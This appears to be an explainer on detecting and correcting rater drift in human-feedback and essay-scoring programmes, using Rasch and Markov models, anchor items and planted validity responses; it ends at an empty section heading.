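# Detecting and correcting rater drift in long-running human feedback pipelines

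## What rater drift is and why it is hard to see

Rater drift is a change over time in how people judge responses of the same quality. Raters may score school essays, compare two chatbot answers or mark text as harmful. Testing programmes also call them readers or markers, and AI companies call them annotators or labellers. Educational testing has worked on the problem for decades, because the same essay should get the same score in different years. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a manual from the American testing organisation ETS, defines drift as a change in the "implicit standards" that raters use. Because these standards are implicit, scores can move even when the written rules stay the same.

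Suppose a company pays raters to label 10,000 chatbot responses a month as harmful or acceptable. They label 8% harmful in January, 6.5% in February and 5% in March. The chatbot may have improved, but at least four different things could have produced these figures.

- The responses became safer. A new version of the model went live in February and writes fewer harmful answers.
- The raters became more lenient. Of every eight responses that they would have flagged in January, they now let three through.
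- The mix of raters changed, although no single rater did. Say strict raters flag 10% of what they see and relaxed ones flag 4%. If the strict ones do two-thirds of the work in January, the overall share is 8%. If they do one-sixth of it in March, the share is 5%.
- The company rewrote the guidelines. Perhaps three in every eight harmful labels in January went to responses that repeated a slur the user had typed first, and the new rules allow that.

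A little algebra shows why the monthly figure cannot settle the matter. Let π be the share of responses that are harmful under the guidelines in force. Let rater *j* do a share *w* of the work, flag a share *h* of the harmful responses and wrongly flag a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then:

share labelled harmful = sum over all raters *j* of *w*ⱼ × [π × *h*ⱼ + (1 − π) × *f*ⱼ]

Safer responses lower π. Rater leniency lowers *h* and *f*, and a new mix of raters changes the *w*'s. New guidelines change which responses count as harmful, so π changes even though the responses haven't. The company observes only the left-hand side of the equation.

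Good records help with part of this. If the company keeps each rater's identity, it can plot one line per rater to check whether a change in the mix of raters explains the trend. If it dates its guidelines, it can look for a step on the day they changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to outside analysis often carry timestamps but do not reliably identify the raters. Even perfect records would not distinguish safer responses from more lenient raters, since both make every rater's line fall.

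All four causes can occur at once. In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal into the people who rate Google's Gemini chatbot for the contractor GlobalLogic. Casilli (2025), a sociologist quoted in the article, reposted it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater had worked on Gemini 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, so the responses being rated were changing. GlobalLogic expanded its group of specialist "super raters" from 25 to almost 2,000, and layoffs in 2025 then reduced its whole rating workforce to roughly 1,500. In April 2025 raters received new guidelines under which a response that repeats a user's hate speech is no longer a safety violation, as long as the model did not generate it. Google told the newspaper that its hate speech policies had not changed, though in December 2024 it had added an exception to its prohibited-use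 policy for cases where public benefit outweighs the harm. The responses, the raters and the guidelines therefore all changed, but there is only a hint of the fourth cause, a change in leniency. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, and a rushed rater might let more through or might flag more to be safe.

Rewriting a guideline is a deliberate change and needs different treatment from drift. McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, an introduction to how ETS scores written answers, gives the example of whether Pluto is a planet. When the facts change, a correct answer can become incorrect, and subject experts have to decide whether the question can still measure change over time. Labels that raters gave under old safety rules have the same problem. Automated methods such as the one in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) are appealing partly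 because they need little human data and are easy to update when the desired behaviour changes.

### Four ways to judge badly, and how each can drift

Testing researchers call the patterns of error in individual raters' scores "rater effects". The table shows invented scores for five essays. Each essay has an expert score, which a panel of experts has agreed on and the programme treats as correct.

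| | Scores for five essays, weakest to strongest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 |
| Severe rater | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate rater | 3, 1, 4, 5, 2 | 3.0 |
| Rater who overuses the middle | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 |
| Inconsistent rater, first reading | 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.0 |
| Inconsistent rater, second reading | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 |

Only the severe rater stands out in the averages, which is a fair warning about any monitoring that watches averages alone.

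Severity is how far a rater's scores fall below those that other raters would give the same responses; the opposite is leniency. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, describe severity as a drop in a rater's average score that the quality of the work does not justify. On safety labels, a severe rater flags more responses than other raters would. Severity drifts when the gap between the rater's scores and those of other raters widens, narrows or changes sign. A constant gap can be subtracted once its size is known, but a changing gap has to be estimated again for each period.

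Accuracy is closeness to the expert scores. A severe rater is inaccurate too, but in a predictable direction, whereas the scores of the inaccurate rater in the table more or less fail to reflect the order of the essays. Drift in accuracy means that the errors grow or shrink over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives a clear example from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small pictures in sequence, with 94.9% accuracy on average. One worker improved over the first pictures, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The paper's three example workers were chosen because their curves showed such patterns, so they are little evidence of how common the patterns are.

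Drift in raters' ability to tell stronger from weaker responses may do more damage than drift in severity. In a 2011 doctoral thesis, *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring*, Park followed raters month by month on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, then simulated drift. In the simulations, changes in severity had only a minimal effect on whether responses were placed in the right category. Discrimination, Park's term for the ability to tell stronger from weaker responses, had a greater effect.

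Centrality is the overuse of the middle of a rating scale. The rater's scores vary less than the quality of the work, so strong essays score too low and weak ones too high. A rater drifts towards centrality by choosing the safe middle score more often as the weeks pass, and away from it by using the extremes more. This can happen in a five-point comparison of two chatbot answers, where the middle score is a tie, but not with a harmful-or-acceptable label, which has no middle. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) studied the scoring of an American school examination in English literature and found that some raters' accuracy changed as the scoring progressed, while others changed how they used the scale.

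A rater is inconsistent when they judge the same response differently on different occasions. A rater can drift by becoming more erratic, but most inconsistency is not drift, because it has no direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. The first gave the same label both times on 61 items, and the second on 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is far too few to prove anything. Yet the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on items from 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day, and the rate was flat within each batch. A check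 on 80 repeats can easily miss a shift of that size.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that inconsistent scoring is common in two widely used preference datasets. It counts a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent when the same annotator's scores for them differ by 15 points or more. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since the prompts are not identical.

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) lists two more effects. The first is a halo, where a rater's general impression affects the scores for separate criteria, as when a fluent answer also gets high marks for factual care. The second is severity that depends on who or what the rater is judging, such as one type of task or one group of students. Like the other effects, both can appear, grow or fade over time.

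### One rater's drift and everybody's

So far the drifting rater has had colleagues who stood still. Sometimes the whole group moves, and then the usual check, which is to see whether raters agree with each other, stops working. Write the score that rater *j* gives to response *i* at time *t* as:

score = quality of *i* − usual severity of *j* − *j*'s own drift by time *t* − drift shared by all by time *t* + noise

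When two raters score the same response on the same day, subtracting one score from the other cancels both the response's quality and any drift the raters share. Their scores will therefore agree as well as they ever did, however far the group has drifted. As McClellan writes, two raters can agree "and both be wrong in the same way".

When raters label responses as harmful or acceptable, their raw agreement can even rise as they grow lenient together. Two raters who each flagged 8% of responses at random would agree on about 85% of them, mostly because neither flagged them. If each flagged 5%, they would agree on about 90%.

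Adding raters does not remove drift that they share. Averaging reduces the drift particular to each rater, provided that some drift up and others down, but it leaves the shared drift unchanged. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about preference labels. They hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under the same stressful conditions might come to prefer different answers, and they propose a way to test this but have not shown that it happens. The statistical point holds whatever the cause. McClellan lists new training materials, a different emphasis from a trainer and a new intake of raters as sources of drift in test scoring, and any of these could shift a whole group.

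Agreement between raters can also result partly from pressure. According to the Guardian investigation, GlobalLogic raters whose ratings differed held consensus meetings, and one rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing answers. Agreement figures calculated after such a meeting would overstate how much the raters had agreed on their own.

To catch shared drift, a programme needs to compare its current raters with something outside the group. Eckes distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares a rater with other raters, from an external one, which compares the rater with scores that experts have agreed on. Scores from an earlier period can also provide an outside comparison.

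Shared drift appears to be modest in testing programmes. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, compared 1,329 raters in a US school testing programme with expert scores and found no collective change in accuracy over time, although individual raters varied from day to day. Measurement Incorporated, an American scoring company, describes research on severity across test administrations that found mathematics scoring relatively stable and English scoring shifting slightly to moderately, in both directions. The total effect was under one point on scales that span more than 400. These programmes put a lot of work into keeping raters consistent, so the figures are a poor guide to drift in programmes that don't.

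### How the scores and labels come about

In large testing programmes like those McClellan describes, raters first study a rubric, which sets out what earns each score, and then practise on responses that experts have already scored. To qualify, they must match the expert scores on a further set. Those who fail are retrained and can try once more, but those who fail again cannot score live responses that shift. Raters must requalify at the start of every shift. They score live responses in teams of about six to ten under a scoring leader, who rereads a random sample of each rater's work, discusses mistakes with them and can have their scores cancelled. Statisticians also monitor the scoring figures for each rater and for the whole pool.

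AI companies usually buy their labels. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract in which the company and a vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the first batches used partly for calibration. To produce a preference label, a rater reads a prompt with two responses and marks which is better, often on a scale of five or eight steps that the company then reduces to a binary choice. To produce a safety label, a rater judges a single prompt or response against a harm policy. The company uses the preference labels to train a reward model to predict what people prefer, commonly through the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices, so the reward model also learns any drift in those labels. The company then trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model.

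Drift is harder to see in AI work than in testing programmes, which can set the same question again the next year. AI teams want labels on responses from their current family of models, as Lambert explains, so the material changes whenever the model does. Published advice is also limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and offers only "calibration tasks; periodic audits" as the remedy.

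Testing programmes and researchers have more specific tools:

- Exemplars are responses that trainers show to raters to illustrate what each score means.
- A calibration set is a short set of expert-scored responses that a rater must pass before a scoring session.
- Validity responses also have expert scores, but the programme plants them unmarked among live work to see how raters score when they do not know it is a check.
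- Anchor items are responses that several raters judge, or that raters judge at several times, so that a statistical model such as the many-facet Rasch model can put all the scores on one scale.
- Double scoring gives a response to two raters independently and records how often they agree.
- Hidden repeats are items that the same rater sees twice without notice, which measures self-consistency even where no correct answer exists.
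- Trend rescoring has today's raters score old responses again, to see whether the standard has moved.

Trend rescoring would help most in explaining the falling share of harmful labels. The company could take 1,000 responses from January, 80 of which raters flagged at the time, and mix them unmarked into March's work. If the March raters also flag about 80, the standard has not changed and the new responses probably are safer. If they flag about 50, the standard has changed, and the company still has to check its records to find out whether the cause was leniency, a different set of raters or the new guidelines.

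## Advanced Placement essays: estimating each rater's severity over time

Advanced Placement (AP) exams let American high school students earn university credit, and the English Literature exam asks each student for three essays. *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (Price, 2024) lists 1,815 raters for 389,272 students, or more than 600 essays per rater. When researchers studied drift on this exam in the 2000s, each essay had only one rater. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) puts this first among the obstacles to monitoring. With one score per essay, a rater's low scores could be due to either strict scoring or weak essays.

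Testing researchers usually separate response quality from rater severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates both together. A facet is anything that systematically affects scores, such as the response, the question or the rater. Linacre introduced the model in 1989, and researchers have since used it outside exams, including on ratings of hate speech.

### From odds to severity

The model is easiest to follow with a pass-or-fail score:

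log(chance of a pass ÷ chance of a fail) = quality of the response − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater

All the terms are in logits, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose an essay's quality minus the item's difficulty is 1.0 logit. If the rater's severity is 0, the odds of a pass are about 2.7 to 1, a chance of 0.73. If the severity rises to 0.6, only 0.4 logits remain, the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1, and the chance of a pass falls to 0.60, so about 13 more of every 100 such essays fail. For an excellent essay, 4 logits above the item's difficulty, the same rise in severity lowers the chance of a pass only from 0.98 to 0.97.

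Essay scales have more than two scores, so the full model applies the same idea to each step from one score to the next:

log(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the chance of score *k*, and the threshold sets how hard it is to get *k* rather than *k* − 1. On a four-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the essay in the example would average 3.09 from a rater of severity 0 and 2.74 from a rater of severity 0.6. Its chance of the top score would fall from 0.30 to 0.16.

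A computer program then searches for the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best account for all the scores at once. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, applies this method to 18 raters' scores of essays from an exam in German as a foreign language. Rater 14 gave an average score of 3.45 and Rater 10 an average of 3.48, so their averages made them look equally strict. The model put Rater 14's severity at 1.83 logits and Rater 10's at −1.02, because Rater 10 had scored weaker essays. The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the span between the weakest and strongest students, even after extensive training.

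### Adding time to the model

A model with one severity per rater cannot show drift at all. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, sets out the usual ways of adding time. The simplest is a term that all raters share in a given period, which may be an hour, a day or a scoring session:

log(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality − item difficulty − severity of rater *j* − shift in period *t* − thresholdₖ

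If every rater becomes 0.6 logits stricter by the third day, the shift for that day is 0.6. But if half the raters become stricter by 0.6 and the other half more lenient by 0.6, the shift is zero, and the model gives no sign that anything has happened. To find out who moved, the analyst has to give each rater a separate severity in each period:

log(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality − item difficulty − severity of rater *j* in period *t* − thresholdₖ

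| Severity in the model | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One value per rater | Constant differences between raters | All change over time |
| One value per rater, plus a shared shift per period | Movement of the whole group | Which raters moved, and movements that cancel out |
| One value per rater per period | Each rater's own path | Changes confined to one question |
| One value per rater, question and period | A rater who becomes strict on one question only | Changes in accuracy or in use of the middle scores |

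None of the four versions has a term for accuracy or for overuse of the middle of the scale. The more detailed versions also have many parameters to estimate. With 1,000 raters and seven days of scoring, a separate severity for each rater on each day means 7,000 severities, each estimated from one day's scores.

Sometimes the analyst knows when a change is likely. If supervisors have corrected a rater, for example, the Council of Europe chapter suggests entering that person in the data as two raters, one before the correction and one after. This requires estimating only one extra severity. The same method would work when a company rewrites its guidelines, with every rater split in two at that date.

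### Why the estimates need shared responses

The model can compare two raters only if a chain of shared responses links them. Testing researchers call an assignment of work that links all the raters this way a connected design. For example, with four raters and ten students, if all four raters score one student and each of the other nine has only one rater, 13 readings connect all the raters, compared with the 40 needed for every rater to score every student.

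Now suppose that raters 1 and 2 both score one group of students, while raters 3 and 4 both score another. The two pairs have no students in common. If rater 1 gives lower scores than rater 3, rater 1 may be stricter or may have had weaker students, and we can't tell which from the scores, even with many more than 13 readings.

In the German exam, Rater 06 linked the whole panel by reading two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those 34 readings, the panel would have split into separate groups of seven, eight and two raters. This design needs few extra readings, but it is fragile because it relies on Rater 06's severity staying constant. If Rater 06 had become stricter halfway through, the raters whose essays were read late would have looked more lenient than they were.

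Measuring drift also requires that some of the same responses be rated in both periods, to link them. A rater who works in both January and March does not provide this link, because the model gives that rater a new severity in March. The analyst could assume that a few trusted raters have not changed, but whether raters have changed is what the analysis is meant to test.

The reason is how the model sets its zero point. Predicted scores depend only on differences, so adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves them unchanged. Analysts therefore impose constraints. In the German example, Eckes made the raters' severities average zero, did the same for the difficulties of the scoring criteria, made the thresholds sum to zero and left the students unconstrained. A severity of zero then means "as strict as the average rater on this panel", which may not be the right standard and changes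 with the panel's membership. If three reviewers have severities of −0.6, 0 and 0.6 and the strictest leaves, the new average is −0.3, and the two who remain each appear 0.3 logits stricter without having changed.

The constraint can completely hide a drift that all raters share. In this invented example, three raters all become 0.6 logits stricter between January and March, while the new essays are exactly as good as the old ones.

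| | January | March, true values | March, estimated without anchor items | March, estimated with anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's severity | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rater B's severity | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Rater C's severity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average quality of new essays | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Without anchor items, the analyst sets the March severities to average zero, so the entire drift is estimated as a change in the students. These wrong estimates fit the March scores exactly as well as the true ones do, so no test of fit can detect the error. Adding more March essays or raters won't help either.

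Anchor items separate changes in rater severity from changes in essay quality. The programme has the March raters rescore some January essays and holds the quality of those essays at the January estimates. If an essay 1.0 logit above the difficulty of its item now passes 60% of the time instead of 73%, the raters must have become more severe, because the essay's quality has not changed.

Within a single scoring season, shuffling the essays can also link different days. If one rater scores an essay on Monday and another scores it on Thursday, that essay links the two days. But this requires at least two raters per essay, which the AP exam did not have.

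### The AP studies

Wolfe, Myford and colleagues solved the problem with benchmark essays, which are anchor items with expert scores. Before a live AP scoring session, a panel of highly experienced raters chose these essays and agreed on a score for each. The researchers gave copies to the session's raters as they worked, so that essays with only one score each became part of a connected design. They also recorded when each rater began and finished every packet of essays so they could put the scores in order.

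A rater who becomes half a logit stricter during the week may be drifting away from the standard or correcting early leniency. Unlike ordinary anchor items, essays scored by the expert panel show which is happening, because the rater's scores can be compared with the panel's.

The study looked for three kinds of drift: in severity, in accuracy and in the use of individual scores on the scale. For severity, a common index divides the change by its uncertainty:

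*z* = (severity in period 2 − severity in period 1) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE is the standard error, a measure of each estimate's precision. A *z* above about 2 or below about −2 is unusual for a rater whose severity has not changed.

Accuracy requires a separate index, because a rater's errors can grow without changing the average. One option is to track how far the rater's scores on the benchmark essays are from the expert scores. Another is a fit statistic, which compares the unexplained variation in a rater's scores with the amount the model predicts. A value of 1 means the two match. In the German exam, Rater 15 had a value of 1.39, or about 39% more unexplained variation than predicted, and Rater 11 had 0.75. A low value sometimes comes from a rater who gives nearly everyone a middle score, so it isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy. To detect changes in how raters use the scale, the analyst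 can estimate each rater's thresholds in each period and check whether they move closer together or further apart.

Myford and Wolfe used indices of this kind on the 2002 exam to identify the drifting raters mentioned earlier. Any count of such raters needs to be compared with the number expected by chance, because a test at the usual 5% level will flag about 50 of 1,000 raters who have not changed. If a programme flags 60 of its 1,000 raters, most of those warnings are probably false, but if it flags 300, most are probably real.

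Simulation is the best way to check how reliably these methods find raters who drift, because the researcher decides in advance who drifts. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested three pairs of effects. Primacy and recency are changes in severity between the early and late parts of the scoring. In differential centrality, a rater comes to use the middle of the scale more, and in differential extremism, the ends. Raters become more accurate with practice and less accurate with fatigue.

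The Rasch methods were useful for finding primacy, recency, centrality and extremism, particularly when the effects were moderate or large. They did worse on practice and fatigue, where they had a better than 50% chance of catching an affected rater only when the effect was very large. False alarms stayed near the expected rate throughout.

Changes in severity are probably easier to detect because they push every score in the same direction, so the evidence accumulates quickly. Fatigue scatters scores both up and down, and the standard Rasch model has no term for a rater's accuracy. In Park's simulations, changes in how well raters discriminated between strong and weak responses did more damage than changes in severity, so these methods seem more likely to miss the more harmful kind of drift.

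### Using yesterday's severity to estimate today's

Giving each rater a separate severity every day also treats each day's severity as unrelated to the previous day's, although most raters change little overnight. With few scores per day, the estimates fluctuate by chance, so a steady rater can look erratic.

Uto's remedy is a Markov model, in which each period's value depends on the value just before it:

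severity of rater *j* in period *t* ~ Normal(severity of rater *j* in period *t* − 1, *σ*ⱼ)

A rater's expected severity in each period is their severity in the previous one. The model estimates a separate *σ*ⱼ for each rater *j*, which measures how far that rater's severity tends to move between periods and therefore how unstable the rater is.

Suppose a rater's severity was 0 yesterday, and today's scores alone give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. If *σ* is 0.11, which is typical of a steady rater, the model gives most of the weight to yesterday's severity and estimates about 0.07, treating most of the difference as noise. For an unstable rater with a *σ* of 0.67, it treats most of the difference as a real change and estimates about 0.50. These figures assume that yesterday's severity is known exactly, but in practice it is always an estimate.

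The analyst also has to choose a prior distribution for *σ* beforehand, based on how common drift is likely to be. Uto tested several priors on simulated data. When each essay had only two or three raters, a prior that made drift very rare understated real changes in severity. A loose prior made steady raters appear to drift. The recommended default has a typical *σ* of about 0.14, and the choice of prior matters less as scores accumulate.

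In the main simulations, 5 or 10 raters scored 100 to 500 essays over three or five periods. About 60% of the raters were fairly stable and the rest drifted strongly. The table shows the average error in the estimates, measured in standard deviations of the raters' starting severity.

| Raters per essay | Error in severity, periods independent | Error in severity, Markov model | Error in student ability, periods independent | Error in student ability, Markov model |
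|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |
| Three | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| All | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |

The Markov model reduces the error in severity estimates by roughly 25% to 30%, and the absolute gain is largest when data are scarcest. In the sparsest design, with 100 essays, 10 raters, five periods and two raters per essay, each severity estimate is based on about four scores. In that design, the error falls from 0.626 to 0.430, which is still large. All these results come from favourable conditions, though, because Uto generated the data from the same model used to analyse them.

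In the test on real essays, ten raters each scored essays by 134 Japanese university students on a five-point scale. Each rater scored a quarter of the essays on each of four days, in a different random order from the other raters. Uto then asked five more raters to distort their scoring in prescribed ways. Rater 11 had to become stricter every day, Rater 12 had to become more lenient every day, and Rater 13 had to alternate between the two. The other two had to favour particular scores.

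| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 9, no special instructions | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Rater 4, no special instructions | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| Rater 11, told to become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Rater 12, told to become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Rater 13, told to alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

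The model recovered all three patterns. One unit on Uto's scale equals 1.7 logits, so Rater 11's severity increase of 1.51 units is about 2.6 logits. For an essay that was on the border between two neighbouring scores on the first day, Rater 11 had a 50% chance of giving the higher score that day and about a 7% chance on the last. Any method would probably detect drift that large, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well the model detects subtle drift.

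Rater 4 had no instructions to drift, yet has a slightly higher *σ* than Rater 12, who did, because *σ* measures the size of the daily movements and ignores their direction. Rater 12's severity fell every day, by 0.76 in all, while Rater 4's fell and came back up. A programme that looked only at *σ* would rank them about equal, although only Rater 12 ended up with a quite different standard, so the daily estimates need plotting as well.

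Uto also compared versions of the model on WAIC, which estimates how well a model will predict new scores (lower is better). Giving each rater their own thresholds for dividing up the scale lowered WAIC more than adding the Markov link between a rater's severity on one day and the next. On the data from all 15 raters, the thresholds lowered it by 262 and the Markov link by 24. The five instructed raters inflate the figure for thresholds, but with only the ten ordinary raters, the thresholds still lowered WAIC by 123, compared with 18 for the Markov link.

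The model assumes that severity changes gradually, so it may understate a sudden jump after a retraining session or a rule change, particularly for a rater with a low *σ* and few scores. It also assumes that the ability behind every essay comes from one common distribution. When few responses link the periods, comparisons between periods rely on that assumption instead of on the anchor items, and a real improvement in later responses can be mistaken for leniency. The assumption may be acceptable for essays shuffled within one exam, but it would be a poor one for chatbot answers that change with each new version of the chatbot.

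### The effect of the previous response

Uto's time periods are days or sessions, but a rater's judgement may also change from one response to the next. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, October 2026) added two effects that depend on the order of scoring.

The first is a carry-over from the previous case. The model lets a rater's bias on the current response depend on the quality of the one just before it:

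expected bias of rater *j* now = *ρ*ⱼ × quality of the previous response

A positive *ρ* means the rater is stricter after a strong essay. If *ρ* is 0.5 and the previous essay had a quality of 2, severity rises by 1 logit for the next essay. This would lower the chance of a pass for the essay in the first example from 0.73 to 0.5.

Such a contrast effect can look like drift. If responses improve steadily, a rater with a positive *ρ* sees increasingly strong preceding responses and becomes stricter on average, even though the way the rater reacts to them has not changed. Shuffling old and new responses together would spread the effect evenly over both.

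The second addition is a smooth curve for discrimination over the course of a rater's work, which can rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire. Unlike the Rasch models above, this model also allows discrimination to differ between raters and between items, and it has terms for how a rater reacts to a particular case.

Mignemi and colleagues' model does not let a rater's underlying severity drift over time, a difference from Uto's model that they point out themselves. It therefore complements the Markov approach but does not replace it. A programme worried about raters slowly becoming more lenient would still need a severity term for each period.

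In the first real data set, people each smelled and rated ten odours at home. For a sample of 100 raters, discrimination rose from 0.86 times its average level on the first odour to about 1.10 times around the eighth or ninth, then fell to about 1.05. People got better at telling odours apart as they went on, with at most slight fatigue. The evidence for carry-over was weak. Some raters had large estimates of *ρ*, but the uncertainty around them included zero.

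In the second data set, five experts scored 30 dental students on 30 items. The range for every rater's *ρ* again included zero. The records did not give the order of scoring, so Mignemi and colleagues used the order of the students in the file instead, which makes this a weak test of any effect that depends on scoring order.

Model comparison supports the order effects only modestly. On the odour ratings, the new terms that ignore order improved WAIC by about 1,500, and adding the order effects improved it by another 14. On the dental scores, the gains were about 1,060 and 24. In simulations with ten data sets per condition, including order effects cut the error in students' estimated ability from 0.885 to 0.751 when the effects were present and ability followed a bell curve. When the effects were absent, including them raised the error slightly, from 0.709 to 0.744.

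The discrimination curve is also the same for all raters, so one rater's fatigue can cancel out another's practice, just as opposite movements cancel in a shared severity shift. Mignemi and colleagues suggest letting raters deviate from the common curve, but their preliminary simulations indicate that this would require many items and responses.

### How much weight can the estimates bear?

The standard Rasch model assumes that quality is a single dimension, that all raters are equally good at telling strong responses from weak ones, and that a rater's scores are independent once quality, difficulty and severity are accounted for. The last assumption often fails when one person scores the same essay on several criteria, because of the halo effect. Sixty such scores carry less information than sixty separate judgements, so the standard errors come out too small and too many raters appear to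 have drifted. Mignemi and colleagues got a large improvement from adding terms for particular combinations of rater, case and item, which suggests that this is a real problem, at least for odours and dental interviews.

When data are sparse, a programme can miss drift that is large enough to matter. In the German exam, a rater with 60 scores had a standard error of 0.30 logits, and one with 204 scores had 0.15. Suppose a programme wants to detect the drift of 0.6 logits from the first example, which changes the result for 13 in 100 borderline essays. With 60 scores in each of two periods, *z* is only 1.4, so the programme would usually miss the drift. With 204 in each period, *z* is 2.8. Benchmark essays alone will rarely supply that many scores, since each one a rater reads takes the place of a live essay.

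With enough data, however, trivial changes become statistically significant. A rater with 6,000 scores per period might have a standard error of 0.03. A drift of 0.1 logits would easily be significant, yet it lowers a 0.73 chance of a pass only to 0.71. Large labelling projects can collect that many scores, at least across a whole pool of raters. It makes more sense to decide first how large a change in scores would matter, and then test whether the drift exceeds it.

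Better estimates of severity may also do little to improve the scores. In Uto's simulations with two raters per essay, the Markov model removed nearly a third of the error in the severity estimates but only 3% of the error in the estimates of students' ability. Adding a third rater removed about 15%. If the main goal is fairer scores, paying for more readings might therefore work better. The severity estimates are more useful for deciding which raters need attention, and whether to adjust the scores those raters have already given is a separate decision.

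## A US state testing programme: planting expert-scored responses among live ones

Large school testing programmes hide expert-scored responses among the live work every day, in far greater numbers than the benchmark essays in the AP exam study. Palermo analysed one such programme, an English test that about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took in spring 2017. The analysis covers short written answers, such as a paragraph the student had to write or revise, but not full essays. Raters scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

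Raters first had the usual training on a rubric, exemplars and practice responses. To qualify for live scoring, they then had to match the expert score on at least seven of the ten responses in a set, and they could try two sets. Anyone who was two points off on any response failed that set.

Ten responses are too few to tell a good rater from a mediocre one. A rater who matches the experts only 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven right on one set, and a 62% chance of doing so on at least one of two. The rule about two-point errors lowers these chances a little. Palermo found that raters who did better in qualification were only slightly more accurate later. Experience, degrees and a current teaching job made no difference at all. Most of the burden therefore falls on the checks during live scoring:

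- Validity responses made up 5% of the responses that raters scored, and nothing on the screen set them apart.
- A second rater independently scored 15% of the students' responses.
- Supervisors reread the work of particular raters, whom they chose because of poor results on the other two checks.

Planting validity responses and double scoring add about 21 readings for every 100 student responses, not counting any rereading by supervisors. Only the validity responses can reveal drift that all raters share.

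### What the planted responses revealed

The 1,329 raters, in 98 teams, gave 644,670 scores to 15,087 validity responses on 432 items, or about 485 scores per rater and 43 per response. Palermo calculated the absolute difference between each of these scores and the expert score. The average was 0.15, which means that a typical rater agreed with the experts on roughly 85% of responses and was off by a point on the rest.

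The model splits each error into parts:

size of error = overall average + team + item + rater + response + (shared slope + rater's own slope) × days + noise

Days count from the day the rater first scored that item. The shared slope shows any change across the whole pool, and each rater's own slope shows how far that rater departs from it. A simpler version of the model, without the slopes, shows where the errors come from:

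| Source | Share of the variation in errors |
|---|---|
| Teams | 0.7% |
| Items | 2.9% |
| Raters | 2.9% |
| Individual validity responses | 22.1% |
| Unexplained | 71.4% |

Errors averaged 0.163 points on a rater's first day with an item, and the shared slope after that was practically zero, at less than 0.001 points a day in either direction. But adding the slopes greatly improved the model's fit, so individual raters did change, in directions that cancelled out across the pool.

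Palermo also reports considerable day-to-day variation within raters. Some of it must come from which responses each rater was given, because the model allows each rater only a straight line over time. Responses differed greatly in difficulty, and those with varied sentences, sophisticated vocabulary or a young author were harder to score. With ten validity responses a day, differences in difficulty and unexplained noise would together typically move a rater's daily average by about 0.11, even if the rater never changed. The typical difference between raters was only about 0.06, so a supervisor who reacts to one bad day is mostly reacting to chance.

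The finding of no collective change also has limits. Because "days" is counted from a different date for each rater, a sudden shift across the whole pool, for example after a new instruction, would be spread over many values of "days". A straight line would miss an improvement followed by an equal decline. On average, a score came 16 days after the rater's first score on that item, so the study covers weeks of work rather than many months. Because the errors have no sign, a group that moved from slightly too lenient to too severe by the same amount would show no change.

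### Stability across years, and in England

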